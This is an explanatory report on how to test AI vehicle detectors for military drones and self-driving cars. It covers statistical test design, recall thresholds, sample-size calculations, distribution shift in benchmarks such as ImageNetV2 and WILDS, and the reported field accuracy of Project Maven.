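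A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, helps only with trucks that it detects and the first one misses. Operators can also filter out false marks, but they can't catch missed trucks if they look only at the marks. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

Errors can also compound. If the system has to detect a truck, identify its type and locate it, and each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Steps can affect one another too. If the drone follows a road only if it finds the first truck of a six-truck convoy, missing that truck can make it miss the other five.

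At a given recall, the mission result depends on how the misses are distributed. If recall is 80% and misses are independent, the chance of missing all six trucks is 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. If the detector instead finds all the trucks on four missions out of five and none on the fifth, recall is still 80%, but the platoon fails to find the convoy on one mission in five.

Evaluators can delete some of the detector's correct marks to simulate an attack, and they can use the same method to measure directly how recall affects the platoon's success. In a simulation or exercise, they vary the share they delete and record how often the platoon succeeds. Suppose success rises from 50% to 85% as recall goes from 60% to 80%, and then hardly changes because most of the remaining failures come from the radio link. In that case, 80% is a defensible minimum for recall, and money for further improvement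 should go to the radio. The deletions should follow the pattern of the detector's real misses, because the convoy example shows that random deletions could make the system look better than it is.

### Who sets the pass mark

A single pass mark on the weighted score is easy to game. If the drone had to reach 91%, developers could meet that mark by raising accuracy to 99% in clear weather and 92% in haze while letting it fall to 40% in snow. A better rule might require 90% overall and at least 75% in every named slice. The present detector would meet the overall requirement but fail the slice requirement.

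US defence guidance gives a process for setting required values but leaves the values themselves to programme staff. Manual 5000.101 requires the test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how staff will derive others for the mission. The required values come from the "requirements management process", and the manual doesn't include any. In a self-assessment list, CDAO asks teams whether their measures are relevant to the task and the operational context, but leaves them to decide.

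Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for people who run large programmes, describes where the values come from. Staff take a threshold (the minimum acceptable value) and an objective (the value users would like) from the documents that set out users' needs, and copy both into the programme's test plan. The chief developmental tester and the chief engineer develop further "critical technical parameters". For the drone, the users might require a platoon to find a convoy within two hours, and the tester and engineer might translate this into 80% recall from 200 metres. If they get the translation wrong, the drone can meet its technical targets and still fail in soldiers' hands, so developmental and operational tests can give different results. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing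 examines whether a system complies with its contract and can meet its key performance parameters, while operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish the mission with it.

The department's two guidebooks differ on using human performance as the pass mark. The autonomy guidebook recommends that autonomous systems meet or exceed established standards for human operators, although it acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist. The AI guidebook warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or average performance. Human baselines are especially variable for the tasks that AI is likely to take over. A baseline can work if evaluators test specified groups of operators with the images, time limit and screen they will have in the field, and then write the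 result into the requirement as a number.

A system can miss a threshold and still pass. Under the AI guidebook, staff are expected to trade a shortfall in one measure against a better result in another if the mission would still succeed. A detector with 78% recall instead of the required 80% might be acceptable if it raised half the permitted number of false alarms, since operators would have more time to search the video themselves.

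The autonomy guidebook describes another option, task-based certification, in which a system receives approval for one task at a time, much as human operators do in training. The drone could receive approval for clear weather and haze first, and for snow only when a later version scores better. This uses the slice scores directly, but the restriction has to work in practice. Someone must decide whether light sleet counts as snow, and the unit needs another way to find vehicles in conditions the approval doesn't cover.

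CNAS notes that letting staff revise the measures as they learn matches the best practice in industry. It also lets them correct early guesses about what matters to a mission, which are often wrong. But staff under pressure to deliver may choose whichever measure the system passes. A reasonable compromise is to revise the measures freely during development, freeze them before the final test, and also report the result on the original measures if anyone changes them afterwards.

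## How many test cases are enough?

A detector can pass a test by luck, and is more likely to when there are fewer test cases. Evaluators can calculate this risk, but the calculation changes if the cases resemble one another, over-represent edge cases or are reused in several tests.

### A test with no failures

The easiest result to analyse is a perfect one. Suppose the drone's detector gets all n test cases right, and the cases are independent and representative of use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

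(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A bound of 1% therefore requires 299 cases without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. Testing that would require about 300 million cases, and another 300 million for each group of people that evaluators check separately.

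Makers of automatic emergency brakes can do the same calculation with distance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain an example from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, in which a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. If A is the highest acceptable number of such events per kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is worse than that, the car has to drive −ln(α)/A kilometres without one. The standard's example uses a confidence level (1 − α) of only 67%. Raising it to 95% would nearly triple the distance.

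The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a one-in-20 chance of passing the 299-case test. It is not the probability that a detector that passes has a failure rate below 1%. If developers submit only detectors that fail at least 1% of the time, none of those that pass will meet that standard.

A short test can also reject good detectors. One that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing a test size that limits both kinds of mistake. To have at most a 5% chance of rejecting this detector and at most a 5% chance of accepting one at the 1% limit, evaluators need about 3,130 cases and must allow some failures.

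When failures do occur, evaluators can calculate an exact binomial interval. For k failures in n cases, the upper end of a 95% interval is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. The lower end is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of k or more failures. The detector in the first example found 80 of 100 vehicles, so its true recall could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. It found two of the ten vehicles in snow, so the interval for its recall in snow is 3% to 56%.

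### Frames from the same flight

All these figures assume independent cases, which neighbouring video frames are not. The within-flight correlation, ρ, measures how much alike the results from one flight are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if every frame of a flight gives the same result. For flights of m frames each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

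Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, if 3,000 frames come from 30 flights of 100 frames each, with a within-flight correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 3,000 frames then carry about as much information as 144 independent ones. If the detector made no mistakes on them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent frames.

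Saving more frames from the same flights hardly helps. With 1,000 frames per flight, the effective sample rises only from 144 to 149. But 300 flights of ten frames each would have an effective sample of 1,071, with the total still at 3,000 frames.

Evaluators can estimate the correlation from how much the score varies between flights. For a detector with 80% average recall, a correlation of 0.2 means that a flight's underlying recall typically differs from the average by about 18 percentage points. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) notes that if scores vary widely between test sets, the sets may be too small or the model may not be robust.

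When no test fails, there is no such variation to measure, so evaluators can count whole flights instead. Thirty flights without a failure support the claim that fewer than about 10% of flights would contain one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses cases where assessors are unsure whether tests are independent. Surprisingly, a record that includes some failures can eventually justify near-complete confidence in a bound on the failure rate. Consecutive failures call for more testing than the same number spread out, because they suggest that test results are correlated.

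### Test sets with extra edge cases

Results from a test set enriched with edge cases have to be weighted by how common each condition is in the field before they give a field failure rate, as with the nine pairwise flights. The detector in that example misses 10% of vehicles in ordinary weather and 70% in snow, or 13% overall in a region where 5% of vehicles are in snow. On a test set of 300 vehicles in ordinary weather and 100 in snow, its unweighted miss rate would be 25%.

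When testers choose the number of cases in each group, or stratum, and then weight the results, statisticians call it stratified sampling. The standard error of the weighted estimate is:

√(sum over groups of W² × r × (1 − r) / n)

Here W is a group's share in the field, r its miss rate and n its number of test cases. With a stratified sample of 300 ordinary vehicles and 100 in snow, the standard error of the overall miss rate is 1.7 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 400. But the random sample would contain only about 20 vehicles in snow, so its standard error for the miss rate in snow would be about 10 points, compared with 5 for the stratified sample.

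The formula doesn't account for errors in the weights. If 10% of vehicles are actually in snow, the true miss rate is 16%, and collecting more images won't reveal the mistake. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that for self-driving cars the right weights also change over time, for example when a city builds new roads.

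### Importance sampling for rare failures

If a failure occurs once in n cases, evaluators need about n random cases to see it once. Importance sampling extends the idea of weighting to such rare events. Testers draw dangerous cases more often than they would occur in use, then give each failure a weight that cancels the exaggeration. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

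estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over failures of p(x)/q(x)

N is the number of cases tested, p(x) is the probability of case x in use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the detector fails half the time in heavy snow at a shallow angle, a combination that makes up one in 10,000 cases. The true failure rate is one in 20,000. In a simulator, evaluators make the combination appear in half of 1,000 cases, and the detector fails in 250 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Random sampling would need nearly seven million cases to be as precise.

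The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the detector also fails on one in 10,000 ordinary cases, its true failure rate is three times as high. The 500 ordinary cases in the test have only a 5% chance of including one of those failures, so evaluators would probably report the lower figure, with a standard error too small to suggest a problem.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests importance sampling on a simulated car that has to brake behind another. About 0.85% of starting situations ended in a collision, most of them near the edge of the permitted range, where random sampling seldom picks points. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials with ordinary sampling, and to the number of trials itself with importance sampling. At those rates, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100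 times as many ordinary trials but only ten times as many with importance sampling. The method used a learned map of the dangerous region that missed some of the failures.

The saving can be much larger for rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often AI agents would produce each of more than 300 unlikely outcomes, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, after allowing for its extra computing. They could check their results against independent estimates of the true probabilities, but evaluators of a new weapon usually can't do this.

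### The price of many slices

Running the 299-case test in each of the drone's 81 combinations of conditions would take 24,219 cases. How much luck matters then depends on how evaluators use the results.

Requiring the detector to pass in every combination doesn't raise the risk of approving a bad one, because a detector that falls short in even one combination still has at most a 5% chance of passing there. It does make good detectors more likely to be rejected. A detector that failed in only 0.01% of cases, a hundred times better than required, would have a 9% chance of getting through all 24,219 test cases without a failure.

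If evaluators instead approve combinations one at a time, some bad ones will pass by luck. If all 81 had a failure rate just over 1%, about four would pass. To keep the chance of even one false approval below 5%, evaluators can divide the 5% by 81, which raises the requirement from 299 cases per combination to 736. With only four named slices, the requirement would be 437 cases per slice.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a less wasteful correction to rank several robot control programs by comparing them in pairs. Each comparison starts with a share of the permitted error, and once a comparison is settled, its share passes to those still undecided. The method also chooses which program to run next, based on where a trial would be most useful. On real robots, it needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with statistical guarantees.

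### Stopping early or carrying on

Evaluators often want to check results before a test is finished, or to extend it after a disappointing result. Suppose they plan 299 cases with no permitted failures and see one failure. A test planned in advance with one permitted failure takes 473 cases, so they add 174 more. If the detector still doesn't pass, they extend the test to 628 cases with two permitted failures, and then to 773 with three. A detector at the 1% limit would pass any one of these tests about 5% of the time, but with all four chances it passes about 11% of the time.

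A sequential test is designed for repeated looks at the results. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. After each case, evaluators divide the probability of the results so far for a good detector, say one with a 0.2% failure rate, by their probability for a detector at the 1% limit. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Evaluators pass the detector if the ratio reaches 20. For a detector at the limit or worse, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often they look. They can also fail the detector if the ratio drops to 0.1, which would happen if it failed twice in the first 100 cases.

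| Failures | Cases needed, fixed test | Cases needed, sequential test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

In the fixed test, evaluators must choose a row before they start, but in the sequential test they can use whichever row they reach. The sequential test needs 74 more cases to pass a perfect detector, but one unlucky failure doesn't force evaluators to start again. Betschinske and colleagues consider this flexibility the main advantage. They warn that the guarantee holds only if the worse of the two rates meets the requirement. An earlier proposal for cars compared a barely acceptable car with an even worse one, so it didn't limit the chance of passing a car that was slightly too dangerous.

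Robotics researchers have developed newer sequential tests because each trial takes a person's time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares two control programs by how often each completes a task. Its test stops early when one is clearly better and makes no decision if the two are too close. It used up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports using 25% to 35% fewer trials than tests of fixed size, and fewer still when testers also gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. Sequential testing saves the most trials when the answer is obvious and few when a detector is close to its limit.

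*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a different kind of stopping rule, for driving software tested in a simulator whose scenes come from a generative model. Testers stop when the most recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the interval around the failure rate is narrow enough. The tests must also include all required conditions, and few runs may contain simulator errors. The rule is a sensible way to decide when further simulation is no longer worthwhile, but meeting it doesn't show that the software performs acceptably, since a detector that steadily failed 30% of the time could satisfy every criterion. The tolerances also matter, because even if the last 500 runs revealed no new kind of failure, new kinds could still appear in about 0.6% of runs.

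### Retrained versions

Each retrained version needs its own test. The AI guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from their results. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. If developers submit ten versions that are all at the 1% limit, and each faces a separate 299-case test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators who expect ten versions can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the requirement to 528 cases per version.

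Finding out whether a new version is better than the old one takes fewer cases if both run on the same images. Suppose that among 400 vehicles, the new version finds ten that the old one missed and misses six that the old one found. Recall has risen by 4/400, or one percentage point, with a standard error of √16/400, also one point. With two separate sets of 400 vehicles, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, and matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about eight times as many vehicles. The shared images still become less reliable as a test with repeated use.

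Some statistical methods use evidence from the old version of a system to assess the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites work that does this for self-driving cars under the assumption that the change was an improvement. Evaluators of a retrained detector are usually still trying to establish that.

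### Driving to safety

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016), which examines how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. US drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For deaths, the zero-failure calculation gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

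| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failures, and a rate no higher than human drivers' | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures use 95% confidence, and the last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

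One objection is that 100 cars is far too few. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place. A large fleet's driving record can show that it has been safe, but someone has to approve the fleet before that record exists.

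Driverless fleets have since become large enough to supply some of this evidence. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that cars injure people half as often as human drivers do takes about 16 million miles, which Waymo has far exceeded. Showing the same for deaths would take about 1.1 billion. However, the software changes during those miles, and a taxi company's routes differ from the national mix of roads used for the human figures.

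### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about the car from before its first mile. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, start from what assessors already have reason to believe about the car, for example because engineers have verified a backup safety system. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires assessors to state only part of that belief and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the car.

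Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and they want 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of their belief sits just above the human rate, H. After n miles without a death, the odds in the car's favour are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.9 × H × n)

These odds have to reach 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, which takes 76 million miles. Assessors who started with 50% confidence would need 300 million miles, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, and those who started with 10% would need 524 million.

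The 90% is hard to justify. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn experience with earlier cars into a starting belief, and they recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely until one exists. In 1993, Strigini and Bev Littlewood showed that test flights were too few to add much confidence that an airliner would have less than one accident in a billion hours. To make that claim with high confidence, engineers needed almost all of the confidence before the flights began.

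### Simulated miles and staged release

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use an invented example to show how to check a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the real and simulated estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and meets the 95% requirement. Finally, they run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

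That narrow interval is for the rate in the simulator. If the real rate could differ from the simulated one by up to two percentage points, it could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval from about 2% to 5%, so the 50,000 simulations have added little to what testers know about the real rate.

Testers can also reduce the driving needed by measuring a more common event that leads to the rare one. Emergency-braking software may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. If it makes a false prediction every 1,000 kilometres, and one in 1,000 of those triggers the brakes, the car brakes for no reason once in a million kilometres. Testers can measure how often false predictions occur in a fairly short drive, and estimate the share that trigger the brakes by replaying recordings from earlier cars. This works only if the new car makes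 the same kinds of false prediction on those recordings as it does on the road. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing road tests, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace them.

Staged release limits the harm that could result from the uncertainty left after testing. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a small fleet operates first, and its safe record supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. For example, if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, 1,000 missions without a failure would give a 91% chance (1,001/1,101) that the next 100 would also be free of failures. The chance for the next 1,000 would be only about 50%, so the fleet should grow in small steps.

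The fleet's records have to be detailed enough for this. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures," assessors wouldn't know how many were missed dangers, and Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can make a system look safer than it is. Some errors are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what the car would have done otherwise to know whether the braking was necessary.

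## Do results on these test sets predict performance in the field?

A statistical bound on a detector's failure rate holds only if the images in the field resemble those in the test. They usually differ somewhat, so researchers have checked how well test results hold up on new data. A test set might rank systems correctly, predict how far their scores will drop in new conditions, or reveal the failures that matter, and it can do one of these without the others.

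Suppose detector A finds 90% of vehicles on the drone's test set and detector B finds 85%. In a winter campaign they find 60% and 50%. The test set ranked them correctly but did not predict the drops of 30 and 35 points. If both detectors also miss every truck parked under a bridge, none of the four figures would show it.

### Does the order hold?

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNetV2, a new set of test images for the ImageNet photo benchmark. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced the original test set. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same years, paid online workers to check them under the same instructions, and picked 10,000. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new images.

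| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse, but the order hardly changed. The models that swapped places at the top had scores within each other's margin of error. A straight line fits the results well:

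new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

John Miller and colleagues found the same kind of relationship much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Models that did better on familiar data also did better on satellite images from later years and on wildlife photographs from new cameras. This helps a buyer who only has to choose between two contractors.

Miller's group found that the relationship was weak for tissue slides from a new hospital and for some artificial corruptions. Damien Teney and colleagues (2022) then found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy after the shift. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. The ranking also reversed in Shaya's radar experiment, where the whole-image network did better than the vehicle-only one on familiar scenes but worse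 on new ones.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the linear trends arise partly from which shifts researchers chose. If a shift breaks a misleading association, such as the one between a tank and the grass around it, the models that relied on it most should lose the most accuracy. A benchmark on which the models' ranking never changes probably doesn't break any such association, so it is a poor test of whether a model depends on one.

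The line also fails for models trained on very different data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, an older network that was trained on ImageNet and had the same ImageNet score.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
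| Household objects in odd positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

For a model that scores 76.2% on the original images, the formula predicts 64.4% on the new ones. This prediction is almost exactly right for ResNet-101 and about six points too low for CLIP. A buyer with only the ImageNet scores would have had no basis for choosing between the two models, even though they differ by 40 points on oddly placed objects.

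Some of CLIP's advantage comes from training on pictures similar to those in the test sets. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on web images after removing sketches, paintings and similar images, and the models did much worse on such pictures. The web has plenty of sketches but few aerial photographs of armoured vehicles in bad conditions. When Alblas and colleagues ran a recent model of this type on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine, its accuracy was 81%, 88% and 45%.

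A ranking is therefore fairly reliable when the candidates have similar designs and training data. It is much less reliable when one contractor offers a detector trained on the customer's own footage and another offers an adapted foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses).

### How large is the drop?

Recht and colleagues tried to build a test set that would produce no drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They considered three causes: overfitting to the old test images, luck in drawing the new ones, and a real difference between the two sets. With 10,000 images, luck could account for only about one point. If overfitting were the main cause, the later models, which developers had tuned most heavily, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images.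 When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the small number of workers' votes on each image. Recht's team had matched old and new images by the share of workers who agreed with the label. With so few votes, some ambiguous photographs got high agreement by chance, so the new set was harder than it looked. After Engstrom's group corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. If the vote-counting method alone can shift the result by eight points, we shouldn't expect to forecast a detector's drop in an unfamiliar country to within a few points.

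Real changes of place or time can reduce accuracy more. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, such as coming from different hospitals, cameras or years. The reweighting used for the drone's weather can't predict the result at a new hospital, because there is no old score for that hospital. Even when every region appears in the training data, accuracy can differ widely between regions. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

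WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a change of conditions causes a drop in performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the drop was large. They left out a driving dataset, BDD100K, because object recognition did not get appreciably worse in new locations. Defenders of ordinary testing can fairly cite such cases, but nobody knew which changes would be harmless until somebody had labelled the new data and measured performance on it.

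### A pneumonia detector at a new hospital

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored the network by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Unseen X-rays from the same two institutions | 0.931 |
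| X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana | 0.815 |
| Same two institutions, ranking patients only by where they had the X-ray | 0.861 |

The last row explains much of the drop. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH, so a model could score 0.861 just by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Networks could do this more than 99.9% of the time, using differences in how each hospital made and processed its images, but it didn't help them detect pneumonia in the Indiana X-rays.

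This test set was badly divided, much like a random split of video frames, and holding out a whole hospital would have exposed the problem. The tissue-slide dataset in WILDS does hold out a whole hospital. A standard model is about 93% accurate on slides from the hospitals it trained on and about 70% on slides from a new one. But one held-out hospital gives only one estimate of the drop, which may be different at the next hospital. Zech's group compared familiar and outside hospitals five times and found a significant drop in three of the comparisons.

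Newer medical models still have this problem. In 2025, Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested whether ten foundation models for tissue slides treated slides as similar because they showed the same type of tissue or because they came from the same hospital. The hospital strongly influenced all ten models, and tissue type had a greater influence in only one, by a small margin.

### Artificial snow and real snow

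Altering images is the easiest way to simulate bad conditions, but gains on altered images may not carry over to real conditions. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural. Models trained to resist artificial corruptions or attacks did better on those, but usually gained little or nothing on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which later also made CLIP unusually robust to such shifts.

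A method can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another. Koh and colleagues cite one that made models more robust on a standard photo dataset but consistently worse on real satellite images.

They also cite a case where the gain did carry over. Training on photographs with added Gaussian blur improved performance on naturally blurry photographs. The artificial blur closely matched the real blur, whereas few of the corruptions in Taori's comparison resembled the natural shifts. Software-generated snowflakes don't cover a truck's roof as real snow can, so a gain on them would justify a winter test flight for the drone but not replace it.

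### What the Maven figures measure

The most widely quoted field figures for a military detector come from Project Maven, which the US defence department started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It later added satellite images and grew into a targeting system that every US combatant command uses. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, gives these results:

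| | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 84% |
| Maven | about 60% |
| Maven in snow | 30% |

York describes the task as identifying a tank from several types of imagery. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the first two figures for "objects" in general and describes them as test results. Both sources took these figures from Bloomberg, so they count as one report. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) add that the human and machine figures come from the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which makes the comparison fairer.

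None of these accounts gives the number of pictures, the false-alarm rate or the soldiers' score in snow. If the snow test had 20 pictures and Maven got six right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so the gap between soldiers and software in snow could be larger or smaller than the 24 points reported overall.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, describes similar drops elsewhere. She told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Her evidence comes from hundreds of interviews rather than published test reports, but it is consistent with the snow figure and the desert-heavy training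 data.

Critics see this as typical. A January 2026 paper from the Modern War Institute contends that such algorithms are reliable only where the operating environment is consistent with the training environment. Maven's defenders can answer that retraining can raise a low first score. After the team collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, its contractors retrained the models and the scores began to recover. Some of the retraining happened overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Such quick retraining is an advantage over hardware, but it depended on having a long line of enemy tanks to photograph. A force that needs its detector on the first day of a war can't count on having such images.

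### Eighty percent accurate, or wrong half the time

Early reports on Maven also appear to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia.

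Both reports could be true if the first figure is recall and the second concerns precision. Software that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and people, but also marks 100 bushes and shadows, would fit both. Readers can't tell from a press report of "80% accuracy" which figure an operator would experience.

The operators in Somalia had another complaint that neither figure would capture. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. The operators found this so distracting that they stopped using the tool. At 30 frames a second, a detector with 80% recall per frame fails to mark an object in about six frames every second. A test on single images would report the 80% recall but not reveal the flicker, which an hour with an operator would have exposed.

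Yet even this version of Maven was sometimes valuable. During a live raid, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. An average score can't reflect that value either, because detecting that person counts the same as detecting someone standing in an open field.

More recent official claims are about speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, said that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). That time saving does not measure how many identifications were right. NGA has also begun to accredit computer-vision models under a pilot programme, which DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes as a way to assess robustness and reliability. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in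 Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has since set formal criteria and accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Accreditation is the defenders' best evidence that somebody is checking the models, but outsiders would need the scores by terrain and weather to judge whether the checks predict performance in the field.

Kane and Chaudhry, who want Congress to fund independent testing, found no public accuracy figures newer than those from 2024. They claim that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the 2026 campaign against Iran, which involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Outsiders can't check whether insiders know, because any records would be secret. But counting the correct identifications would be difficult, because somebody would have to establish afterwards what was at each location.

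### Failures that no test case covered

Manson's account includes failures that an overall score would not have predicted. In Ukraine, the models couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so commanders couldn't use them to assess damage. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interfere with tracking.

An evaluator could have foreseen most of these failures. Any list of test conditions for a land war in Europe should include snow, forest and wrecked vehicles, and one for a boat should include spray. Defenders of test sets can therefore argue that the method would have worked if the developers had applied it to the right operating domain, but some failures are much harder to foresee.

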